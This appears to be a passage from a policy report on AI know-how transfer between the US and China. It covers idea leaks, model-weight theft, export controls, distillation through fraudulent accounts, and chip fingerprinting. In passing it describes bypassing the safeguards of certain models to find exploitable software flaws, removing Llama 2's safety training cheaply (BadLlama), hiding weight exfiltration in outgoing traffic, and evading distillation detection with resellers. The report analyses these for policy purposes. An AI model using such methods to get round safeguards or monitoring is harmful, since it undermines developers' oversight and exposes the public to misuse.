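Both companies pointed to copied files, so neither had to allege that a secret could be conveyed in a sentence. A researcher who only remembers the right training method leaves little evidence for a court to examine. The lack of successful lawsuits over remembered ideas therefore does not show that such transfers are rare.

Know-how is also difficult to control because a researcher who changes jobs may bring a secret or an unusual talent for making new discoveries, and only the secret belongs to her old employer. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017, and all eight of its authors had left Google by 2023, several of them to found AI companies. Their new colleagues and investors no doubt valued their experience, but the main idea was already public.

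### Can a sentence carry enough?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that some secrets worth $100 million consisted of a few lines of code. He had a reason to stress the danger, because he was also asking for more government help against spies. But the claim is plausible in cases like Chinchilla, where one sentence can save a rival hundreds of experiments. A report that a method failed can also be useful, because a rival can then avoid trying it.

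The history of RLHF suggests that hearing an idea is often not enough to benefit from it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a rival obtaining the technique before its inventors published it, and gaining an advantage in every later generation of models. But researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, and OpenAI described its use in a general instruction-following model only in 2022. Anyone could read about the idea in the years between, but for most of that time language models were not good enough to make full use of it, and few people could have known how important it would become. A leaked idea is therefore most useful to someone who already has a suitable model and good reason to believe the source.

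A rival may also find the idea without a leak. When OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, it explained that the model had learned through reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering, but it did not publish the full method. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model with a paper on how it had used reinforcement learning to get similar behaviour. Outsiders could see from o1 that the general approach worked, which probably helped DeepSeek decide where to concentrate its effort, just as the Moscow group's results encouraged the physicists in Glasgow. However, DeepSeek may have begun similar work before o1 appeared.

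The RAND study reasonably uses DeepSeek to show how algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, but the case does not show the harm from stolen insights, since the study attributes the success partly to DeepSeek's own innovations. Toner warned senators that policy would go wrong if it assumed that Chinese advances rested only on theft. The savings were also smaller than DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million figure suggests, because it covered the computing for one final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

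Running a large training job also takes skill that a written description does not provide. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Most interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Engineers had to find the faulty part and restart the job without losing too much work. If another company had the same training recipe but took half a day to recover from each failure, it would need more than eight months to do the same work.

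Some of the skill of training large models is tacit knowledge, like that Collins found among laser builders, but AI engineers can write more of theirs down. Meta published a logbook from training one of its earlier models, including the crashes and restarts, and much of the recovery process is now handled by software that another company could copy. The larger Chinese companies also have engineers who have run large training jobs of their own. The need for experience therefore probably protects American companies better against newcomers than against strong rivals.

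The need for computing power works in a similar way, although someone who cannot afford to train a large model could still sell a better training method to someone who can. Post-training and deployment methods need far less computing power. A small team can apply them to a model that anyone can download, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that they may deserve particular attention for that reason. A shortage of chips therefore gives some protection to an idea like Chinchilla, but much less to a method that needs little computing power to make an existing model more capable.

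Some valuable insights can thus leak in a single sentence, but they are most useful to rivals that already have nearly everything else they need, as an AI company's closest competitors do.

### How quickly techniques spread

There seems to be no good direct measurement of how long a technique stays inside one company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that some innovations give an advantage for weeks and others for years. The duration is hard to measure because companies rarely announce when they adopted a method, and a rival that reaches the same performance may have done so in a different way.

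Researchers can measure the gap between finished models more easily. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. That gap reflects every difference between the two countries' companies, including chips, data and engineers' skill, as well as any secret methods. Researchers also cannot tell from it whether Chinese companies got a technique through a leak, read about it or invented it themselves.

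The average is still useful for thinking about security. If an American company uses strict compartments to keep a method secret for three years, but Chinese companies usually match its models within seven months, either the method matters less than the company thinks or the Chinese companies are finding good substitutes. The American company would gain more from protecting its newest work than from guarding everything it has learned.

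### China guards its own know-how

The Chinese government has also tried to stop AI know-how from leaving the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The following month, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

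DeepSeek had by then published detailed papers and released its models' weights, so the travel limits could not protect those. The limits could make it harder for a foreign company to hire DeepSeek's researchers or learn their plans. Like the American limits on Chinese visitors, they restrict people because officials cannot supervise what those people say.

China has more direct control over formal deals, as Meta found when it tried to buy Manus, a start-up founded by Chinese engineers. Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and coding. It relied largely on other companies' models, and much of its own know-how lay in getting them to use tools and complete long tasks. The RAND study counts such methods as algorithmic insights too. Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta announced in December that it would buy the company, reportedly for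 more than $2 billion.

In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with its rules on export controls, technology transfer and overseas investment. China could still act against Manus after the company's move to Singapore, partly because its founders were still Chinese citizens. The Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April the state planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Meta can return shares and software, but its engineers will still know whatever Manus's staff had explained to them in the four months since the deal was announced.

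## Model weights

A model's weights are a file, so their owner can count the copies and decide who may open them, whereas Meta's engineers cannot unlearn what Manus's staff told them. Lawmakers can also define the file fairly precisely. The weights are the numbers that developers end up with after training a model. Developers start with a design written in ordinary code and a set of numbers that produce mostly meaningless answers, then run vast amounts of data through the model and adjust the numbers until the answers improve. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), rivals can often read about the design and supporting code or work them out, which may be much easier than training new weights.

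A company can guard a model's weights most easily before it starts selling access to the model. After that, it has to load the weights onto many servers, often in several data centres, and protect them at each site. The bureau accepted that American developers might also need to store models abroad to give foreign customers good service.

### What a thief gets

Toner told senators that someone who steals a leading model's weights gets its abilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. The thief can also modify the model.

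Running stolen model weights takes much less absorptive capacity than using a stolen training recipe. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Twenty-five AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could just hold it, although serving many users would take far more. Meta used 16,384 chips to train its largest Llama 3 model. A chip shortage is therefore much less of an obstacle to running stolen weights than to using a stolen training recipe.

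Stealing model weights is a passive transfer in the Bucy report's sense, but it is far more useful to the recipient than buying a machine. Soviet engineers who copied an American chip still had to learn how to manufacture it, whereas a thief can copy weights perfectly in hours.

Someone who steals a model's weights still doesn't learn how to build the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore regard some insights as more valuable than any single model, since a better training method can improve every later generation. Stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. But if Chinese companies trail American ones by about seven months, a stolen copy of the best American model gives them a one-time gain of about seven months, and the copy loses value as their own models catch up.

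### Moving two terabytes

Model weights are large, which gives them some protection that a short idea lacks. The table shows how long each would take to send over a network at two steady speeds.

| What the thief sends | Size | At 10 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, at two bytes per number | 2 terabytes | 18.5 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same weights, compressed to half a byte per number | 0.5 terabytes | 4.6 days | 1.1 hours |
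| A 100-word paragraph describing an idea | About 600 bytes | Half a millisecond | 5 microseconds |

A person could also say the paragraph aloud in less than a minute, without using the network at all.

A company can protect weights by monitoring how much data leaves the computers that hold them, even if it can't read the data. It can also cap the flow, which Anthropic said in May 2025 it had begun to do. With a cap of 0.9 megabits a second, stealing 2 terabytes would take about seven months, by which time a Chinese company might have a comparable model of its own.

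Caps on outgoing data are harder to use on servers that answer customers, because those servers must send out their answers. An answer of about 350 words is roughly 2 kilobytes, so a service that sends a billion such answers a day sends about 2 terabytes. A thief who could hide 2 terabytes of weights in 1% of that traffic would need 100 days to copy them. Someone with physical access might not need the network, since a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

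Hackers have already taken larger amounts of data from the AI industry. According to Toner, they took 4 terabytes in spring 2026 from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. She said that stealing a leading model's weights would be difficult but possible.

None of this monitoring would detect an idea described in a single paragraph. To stop ideas from leaving, a company would have to read its employees' messages, and even then it would miss their conversations outside work.

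### LLaMA and other losses

The best-known leak of model weights followed an authorised release. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them.

The largest LLaMA model took up about 130 gigabytes, which a gigabit connection can transfer in about 17 minutes. Programmers soon compressed the smallest version enough to run on a laptop. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but it could not recover the ones people had already downloaded.

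Meta released LLaMA through a formal channel, with applications and written terms. It knew whom it had approved, but that could not stop a recipient from sharing the file. In January 2024, a copy of a model from the French company Mistral similarly appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that the copy carried a watermark. A watermark can help a company trace a leak, but only after the file is public.

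Model weights have also been stolen outright, at least from a smaller company. In October 2022 hackers broke into NovelAI, which sold AI-generated stories and pictures, and its image models soon circulated online.

The thefts from leading AI companies that Toner described in April 2026 did not include weights. Someone may still have stolen weights, because a company might not notice a theft or might keep quiet about it, as OpenAI did for more than a year after the breach of its internal messages. Distillation, which she also discussed, copies some of a model's abilities but not its weights.

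### RAND's security levels

In 2024 Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which introduced the five-level scale that the 2026 study adapted for insights. The 2024 study recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access and hardening the software through which people use the model. It also recommended encrypting weights even while chips are using them, once the technology is ready.

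These measures mostly restrict access to a file, so they interfere less with research than the equivalent measures for insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its insights because it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights.

It is hard to know which levels companies have reached. The 2024 study found many improvements companies could make immediately, and Toner was still citing it in April 2026. The 2026 study did not audit any company.

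When Anthropic announced stronger protections for its model weights in May 2025, it said they should stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but did not extend that claim to sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. By that account, the weights were still exposed to the attackers that most concern governments.

### The control-list entry of January 2025

The American government tried to add legal controls to the companies' own security measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that advanced models could help foreign militaries, support cyberattacks and make it easier for non-experts to develop chemical or biological weapons. It was especially worried about weights because a thief could copy them and send them anywhere instantly. It saw some risk even when the recipient was a vetted company in an allied country.

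The rule applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, training DeepMind's Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ operations, or about 1/170 of the threshold. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* notes that the count included later training, such as fine-tuning, and that the bureau did not believe any existing model met the criteria.

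The rule would require exporters to get a licence for every destination, although companies based in 18 allied countries and territories could qualify for an exception. Officials would normally refuse licences for most other recipients. The rule would not restrict customers who used a model over the internet, because they would receive its answers and not its weights.

The rule exempted published weights, on the same principle as older exemptions for openly available information. Sending a controlled model to one customer in India could therefore require a licence, while posting the same weights on a public website would not. The rule also exempted closed models trained with less computation than the most powerful open model. If a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer operations would be exempt.

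The rule applied to many more transfers than officials could easily supervise. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) explains that it also covered weights trained abroad on American-controlled chips. A Chinese company would have needed an American licence to give such weights to another Chinese company inside China. Officials would have had little chance of discovering a transfer that neither company reported.

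Companies were supposed to start complying with the AI diffusion rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the bureau told its officers not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). Industry and allied governments had objected to the rule's effects, including its limits on chip exports. In November 2026, the government removed both the weights entry and the provision on foreign-made weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Because companies never had to comply, the rule provides no evidence on whether licensing keeps weights from a rival.

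It is hard to decide which weights to control. The computing operations used to train a model are easy to count, but if algorithms improve threefold a year, developers could match the performance of a 10²⁶-operation model with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it once covered. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Treasury Department, which was proposing limits on investment in foreign AI companies, wrote that no single measure or threshold could now distinguish advanced models.

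### The letters to Anthropic

The control list no longer has a category for model weights now that the January 2025 entry is gone. But the Commerce Department can still tell a particular company that it needs a licence. It did this on June 12, 2026, in a letter to Anthropic about its new Mythos and Fable models. Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit those flaws.

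The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

A second letter on June 26 let Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners use Mythos 5. Fable returned on July 1 with more safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, published that month. The government published none of this in the Federal Register, where it normally announces its rules.

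Lawyers at Mayer Brown doubted the legal basis. They wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq) that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also treated remote use as an export, although Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought Commerce lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

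The letter shows how tightly a government can control a formal channel when one company runs it. But it worked by cutting off paying customers, most of whom presumably had no hostile purpose, and it did not make the weights harder to steal.

### Publishing weights on purpose

Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, in July 2023 and let businesses use its weights too. Many companies, particularly in China, have since published the weights of their models. Researchers can study and modify these models directly, and a hospital, for example, can run one without sending patient records to an AI company. Users also do not depend on the developer's permission from day to day, which became a stronger reason for foreign customers to use these models after the June 2026 letter.

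Open release can also spread a country's technology. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads, and developers use them as the base for about 40% of new modified models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review. Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many different models. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so this figure probably overstates Chinese models' share of the wider market.

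The main objection to releasing weights publicly is that the developer cannot take them back if it later discovers a danger. A company that sells access instead can close an abusive customer's account. Users can also remove a released model's safeguards. In 2023 Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* that they had undone the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities.

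Rival militaries can download open weights too. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from institutions under the army's main research academy, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model for military questions. Meta said its terms forbade this use. The researchers had trained the model on only about 100,000 military dialogue records, and the report did not show that the army had put it into service. The report is good evidence that licence terms did not keep the weights from military researchers, but it does little to show that the army benefited.

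Supporters of open release argue that a model's risks should be judged against what people can already do using other models, books and the internet. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, concluded that there was too little evidence to restrict open weights and recommended monitoring the risks. That conclusion applied to the models of the time, and the case for restricting a model is stronger if it gives users a dangerous ability they could not get elsewhere.

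Open Chinese models also limit how long American companies can protect an advantage by guarding their weights. In May 2026, the US government's AI testing centre found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. In July, it judged another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. If those gaps persist, guarding American weights would give a general lead of perhaps half a year, though open models may lag by more in particular skills, such as finding software flaws. That lead could still be useful if software companies used the closed model to find and repair flaws before an open model could find them.

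## Copying models through their paid interfaces

A rival that cannot get a model's weights can still use distillation, training its own model on the answers that the AI company sells. According to Toner, Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and it let them transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one that cost less to run.

In the original form of distillation, a small "student" model learned from the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gave to every possible answer. If the teacher rated a picture 90% dog, 9% wolf and 1% car, the student also learned that dogs look more like wolves than like cars. Customers of a commercial language model usually see only the words it produces, so distillation now mostly means collecting those words as training data.

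### From answers to a trained model

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, describes a small case that the developers published openly. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B model.

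In this kind of training, the developer gives the student a problem and adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answer more likely. Over many examples, the student learns patterns, such as ways of breaking a problem into steps, that also work on new problems.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that developers also use a stronger "teacher" model to remove errors from training data and to grade a weaker "student" model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether the student has correctly converted an entire codebase into another programming language.

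Copying a model through its paid interface does not give the developer the model's weights or the method that produced them. Toner told the Senate that distillation works only as part of a larger training process, in which it can speed up or replace some stages. The Shanghai researchers started with a finished model of 72 billion parameters, for which Alibaba had already supplied the chips, data and engineers. The developer also copies only the skills that its questions bring out.

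Distillation is closer than weight theft to active transfer in the Bucy report's sense. A developer can test the student model, find that it writes poor database code, and go back to the teacher model for thousands of database examples. But the company selling the teacher model has not agreed to teach the developer, and often doesn't know what the developer is doing.

### A formal channel used under false names

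Paid access to a model is a formal channel, because the customer accepts written terms and the company can log the requests. Much distillation is legitimate. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, academics distil commercial models for research, and OpenAI offers business customers distillation tools. But OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic forbids this without permission.

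A company that breaks these terms under its own name breaches a contract, but one that opens accounts under false identities is getting technology by fraud, which is covert acquisition through a formal channel. Richard Mueller's front companies bought VAX computers for the Soviet Union in much the same way. An AI company is better placed to stop this than the computer maker was, because it continues to receive the customer's requests after the sale and can close the account.

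Chinese developers have allegedly hidden their identity by using resellers that run many accounts and mix distillation requests with unrelated ones. They can also spread requests across several suppliers of the same model, including cloud companies, so that each supplier sees only part of the traffic.

The law on distillation is unsettled. Reuters reported that distillation itself is not illegal. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* says it is unclear whether systematically collected answers can be trade secrets, and suggests that American laws against unauthorised computer access may fit the use of false credentials better than trade secret law does. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation in June 2026.

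### The accusations of 2026

In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and had found ways around its access restrictions. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, but did not name the company responsible.

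Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to the report, MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about coding and the use of software tools, and DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

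VentureBeat reported that Anthropic linked one campaign to Moonshot because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Only Anthropic and the companies that host its models have the logs that could confirm these figures. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused. OpenAI's and Google's reports of similar conduct make the accusations more credible, although they also compete with the accused companies.

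On April 23, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memorandum alleging "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes the memorandum's claim that these entities used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that President Trump was due in Beijing the next month to seek economic concessions. Officials, unlike the public, could compare the companies' reports with one another and with intelligence.

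The reported numbers kept rising. Anthropic told senators in June that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The increase could reflect more distillation, better detection or a longer counting period.

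The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on September 8, the date given in NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026). It named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu), as well as the three companies Anthropic had originally named. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies listed 18 American models that Moonshot had allegedly distilled.

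The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes them as writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing directed them. The companies could dispute the specific claims by opening their training records, but an independent researcher would need those records or the American logs to check the claims.

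Reuters' November review is much easier to check because most of its sources are of a kind that outsiders can look up. It drew on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. Reuters found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into industry, where companies were developing software to automate it and specialist workers were preparing the training material. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using two OpenAI models to generate training material in languages other than Chinese.

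However, the review is only weak evidence about the campaigns with fake accounts, because people who publish their methods are not hiding them. It also found Chinese government documents encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but none telling companies to distil American models.

Some Chinese models have given the wrong answer when asked who made them. In tests by a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Anthropic's Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung treats this as evidence of distillation. But people post many chatbot answers online, and a model trained on web pages could learn to repeat such a claim even if its developer never sent a request to the American company.

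Cheung also found papers by military researchers. Members of one Chinese army unit distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarised computer code almost as well. The evidence here goes further along the Corson panel's four steps than in most cases, because a military recipient absorbed a skill and measured the result. It does not show that the army put the models into service, and GPT-3.5 was several generations old by then.

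### The core or a supplement?

The September advisory called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. An American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Toner had testified in April that it was unlikely to be the only factor or even the main one. She relied on public information, and the agencies presumably had more. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several, and Cheung, who is strongly critical of the practice, did not consider it decisive.

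Both views could be partly right. A company can organise its work around distilled data while most of its model's ability still comes from computing power and engineering.

The quantities were large. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February amounted to 150–400 billion tokens. Epoch AI put the worked examples used to train DeepSeek's R1 at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS wrote that each company's share would exceed this "by orders of magnitude", but an equal three-way split gives 50–133 billion tokens each, or 8 to 21 times the R1 figure. The real split was very unequal, with MiniMax making more than three-quarters of the exchanges. A count of tokens, like the count of documents that Soviet collectors obtained, does not measure what the recipient gained.

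CNAS also argued that companies in such a competitive market would not run these campaigns unless the campaigns were worthwhile. This is a good reason to think that distillation helps, but it could be worthwhile even if it helped only a little, because answers from a model cost much less than examples written by human experts.

A direct test of distillation's effect would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outside analysts have neither the Chinese companies' starting models nor their data, and CNAS put the cost of the training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI tested publicly available distilled models and found meaningful improvements on particular benchmarks, though the tests were limited and their results may not apply to the largest models.

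OpenAI and Anthropic created something close to an experiment when they tightened their defences. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5 partly because of those defences. Another source said that the defences had also slowed Moonshot, and that the company had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If so, the defences moved demand to other suppliers within the same channel, with no sign of a shift to private contacts.

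These accounts come from anonymous sources, and the new American limits on overseas computing could cause further delays at the same companies. Moonshot had also said in July that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. Still, better defences would probably not delay a company that had little use for distilled data.

### China's reply and the charge of hypocrisy

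American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique in AI development. The Chinese side was open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, the official said, but made no concrete commitments. After the September advisory, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry, CNN reported.

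Distillation is a standard technique, as the American agencies accept, but the reply does not address the fake accounts. According to one of Reuters' sources, Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, so they seem to recognise that there is a line.

Critics also accuse American developers of hypocrisy, because these developers trained their own models on other people's work. Artists, authors and media organisations are suing some of them over it. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that American laboratories used data scraped from the internet, often in ways that may have been improper.

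A distiller that uses fake accounts deceives a supplier whose terms it has accepted, whereas much of the material American companies scraped was on open web pages. An author whose book was used for training without permission may not think this difference matters much. The comparison with scraping weakens the American companies' moral claim to their models' answers, but it doesn't affect whether those answers improved Chinese models or whether a government should worry about the military consequences.

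Some Chinese scholars want to make distillation lawful in China. One at Xiangtan University argued that the American companies' terms were practically unenforceable, because copyright protects expression, not the capabilities that distillation copies. He proposed compulsory licences that would let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the foreign companies objected.

### Traces of restricted chips

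Even a good estimate of distillation's contribution would leave much of China's progress unexplained. Chinese developers do original research and can read methods published anywhere. They have also used advanced American chips, and a November 2026 study found traces of these chips in their published weights.

The study came from Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. Training adjusts a model's random starting numbers but leaves faint traces of them. *SeedPrints* (Tong et al.) found that these traces survive even large-scale training.

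Software generates a model's starting numbers with an algorithm called Philox, which always produces the same sequence from the same seed. The software divides the work among the chip's processing units, so the number of units affects where each random number ends up. The researchers searched for the combination of seed and chip that reproduced the traces. Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips have 148 of these units, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. All four are Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not export to China.

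According to Financial Express, six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April matched Blackwell chips. The researchers estimated that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had each needed thousands of these chips for two to three months. They had first tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%, but the researchers also reproduced some of the matches on physical Blackwell chips.

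A match identifies the type of chip that generated the starting numbers. The developer could have done much of the later training on other hardware, and most of the models showed a mixture of Blackwell and older Hopper chips. The method also cannot locate the chip. A Chinese company could have smuggled it in or rented it in Malaysia, where Nvidia could legally send it, so a match does not prove that anyone broke the law. The method cannot distinguish among several Hopper chips either, including the H800, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and the more tightly restricted H100.

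Three of the companies with Blackwell matches (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) are also among the six in the September advisory. They seem to have had both Blackwell chips and answers from American models, and outsiders cannot separate the effects of the two. The other three companies in the advisory (Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI) appeared to have trained their models on Hopper chips, so access to Blackwell probably does not explain their progress.

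All these influences affect the gap between leading Chinese and American models, which is roughly six to eight months. The advisory says the distillation campaigns began in late 2024, but the seven-month average covers the whole period since 2023, so it doesn't show whether the gap changed after they began. Even a constant gap would not rule out an effect from distillation, which might have offset tighter chip controls.

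Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the gap to widen in the near term. He thought the measures against distillation would first affect the later stages of training, which companies use to update existing models. Limits on rented computing power would do more to delay entirely new models, because these require a large initial training run.

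### Remedies and their costs

The table compares the main remedies as they stood in late 2026.

| Remedy | Cost to ordinary users | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks and blocking | More identity checks, and some wrongly blocked accounts | In use, and reportedly slowing two Chinese developers |
| Secretly altered answers for suspected distillers | Wrongly suspected customers get worse answers without knowing | Recommended in the September advisory |
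| Shared warnings | Less privacy for customers' requests | Part of the April memorandum's plans |
| Trade blacklists and sanctions | Disruption for businesses that rely on Chinese models | The Treasury threatened them in July, and Commerce pointed to that threat again in November |
| The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Depends on the penalties officials choose | A House committee approved it unanimously in April |

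A hypothetical example shows why customer checks can affect many honest users. Suppose a company has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. Its detector catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so more than 90% of the flagged accounts will be innocent. If the company blocks these customers, they can at least complain. If it follows the advisory's suggestion and quietly gives them worse answers, a programmer may spend days looking for a mistake that the company introduced on purpose. The agencies recommended telling legitimate researchers, but the company would first have to identify them.

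Suppliers could reduce such errors by sharing warnings, because each sees only part of a campaign. Toner preferred this approach, partly because it would also help against other kinds of misuse. But customers pay for confidentiality. Amazon's cloud service, for example, promises not to share customers' requests or the answers with the companies that made the models. The law also limits what developers can tell one another about live traffic.

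Just Security wanted the government to go further and penalise the Chinese companies in stages, starting with the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Z.AI's record suggests that this first stage would not be enough. The department put the company on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military, yet the advisory accused it of extracting billions of tokens from American models by mid-2026. A listing restricts exports to a named company, and a company that already uses false names to distil models can get around it.

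Full financial sanctions would be harder to avoid because they could also reach resellers and cloud companies that help with the copying. But they might lead Beijing to restrict exports of rare earths, for which the United States has few other sources. Criminal charges would carry less risk of retaliation, but American courts could rarely bring defendants in China to trial.

All these remedies work better before a developer has collected the answers than afterwards. CNAS pointed out that once one Chinese company has trained a model on those answers and published the weights, other Chinese developers can distil that model freely, and no American supplier could notice.

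## Official and unofficial talks on AI between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials disagree about distillation, but they have promised to warn each other about AI accidents. A useful warning has to describe what a system did, and engineers who compare safety tests have to explain how the tests work. Either explanation could help the other country build more capable systems. The United States faced a similar problem when it wanted its nuclear rivals to look after their weapons properly.

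### Locks for Soviet weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in NATO countries, where allied troops might have got hold of them. Locks on Soviet weapons would also help the United States, since a rogue Soviet officer could start a war that neither government wanted.

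The United States shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which draws on research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Some of this sharing was public, as when John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed the locks at an arms control conference in Michigan in December 1962.

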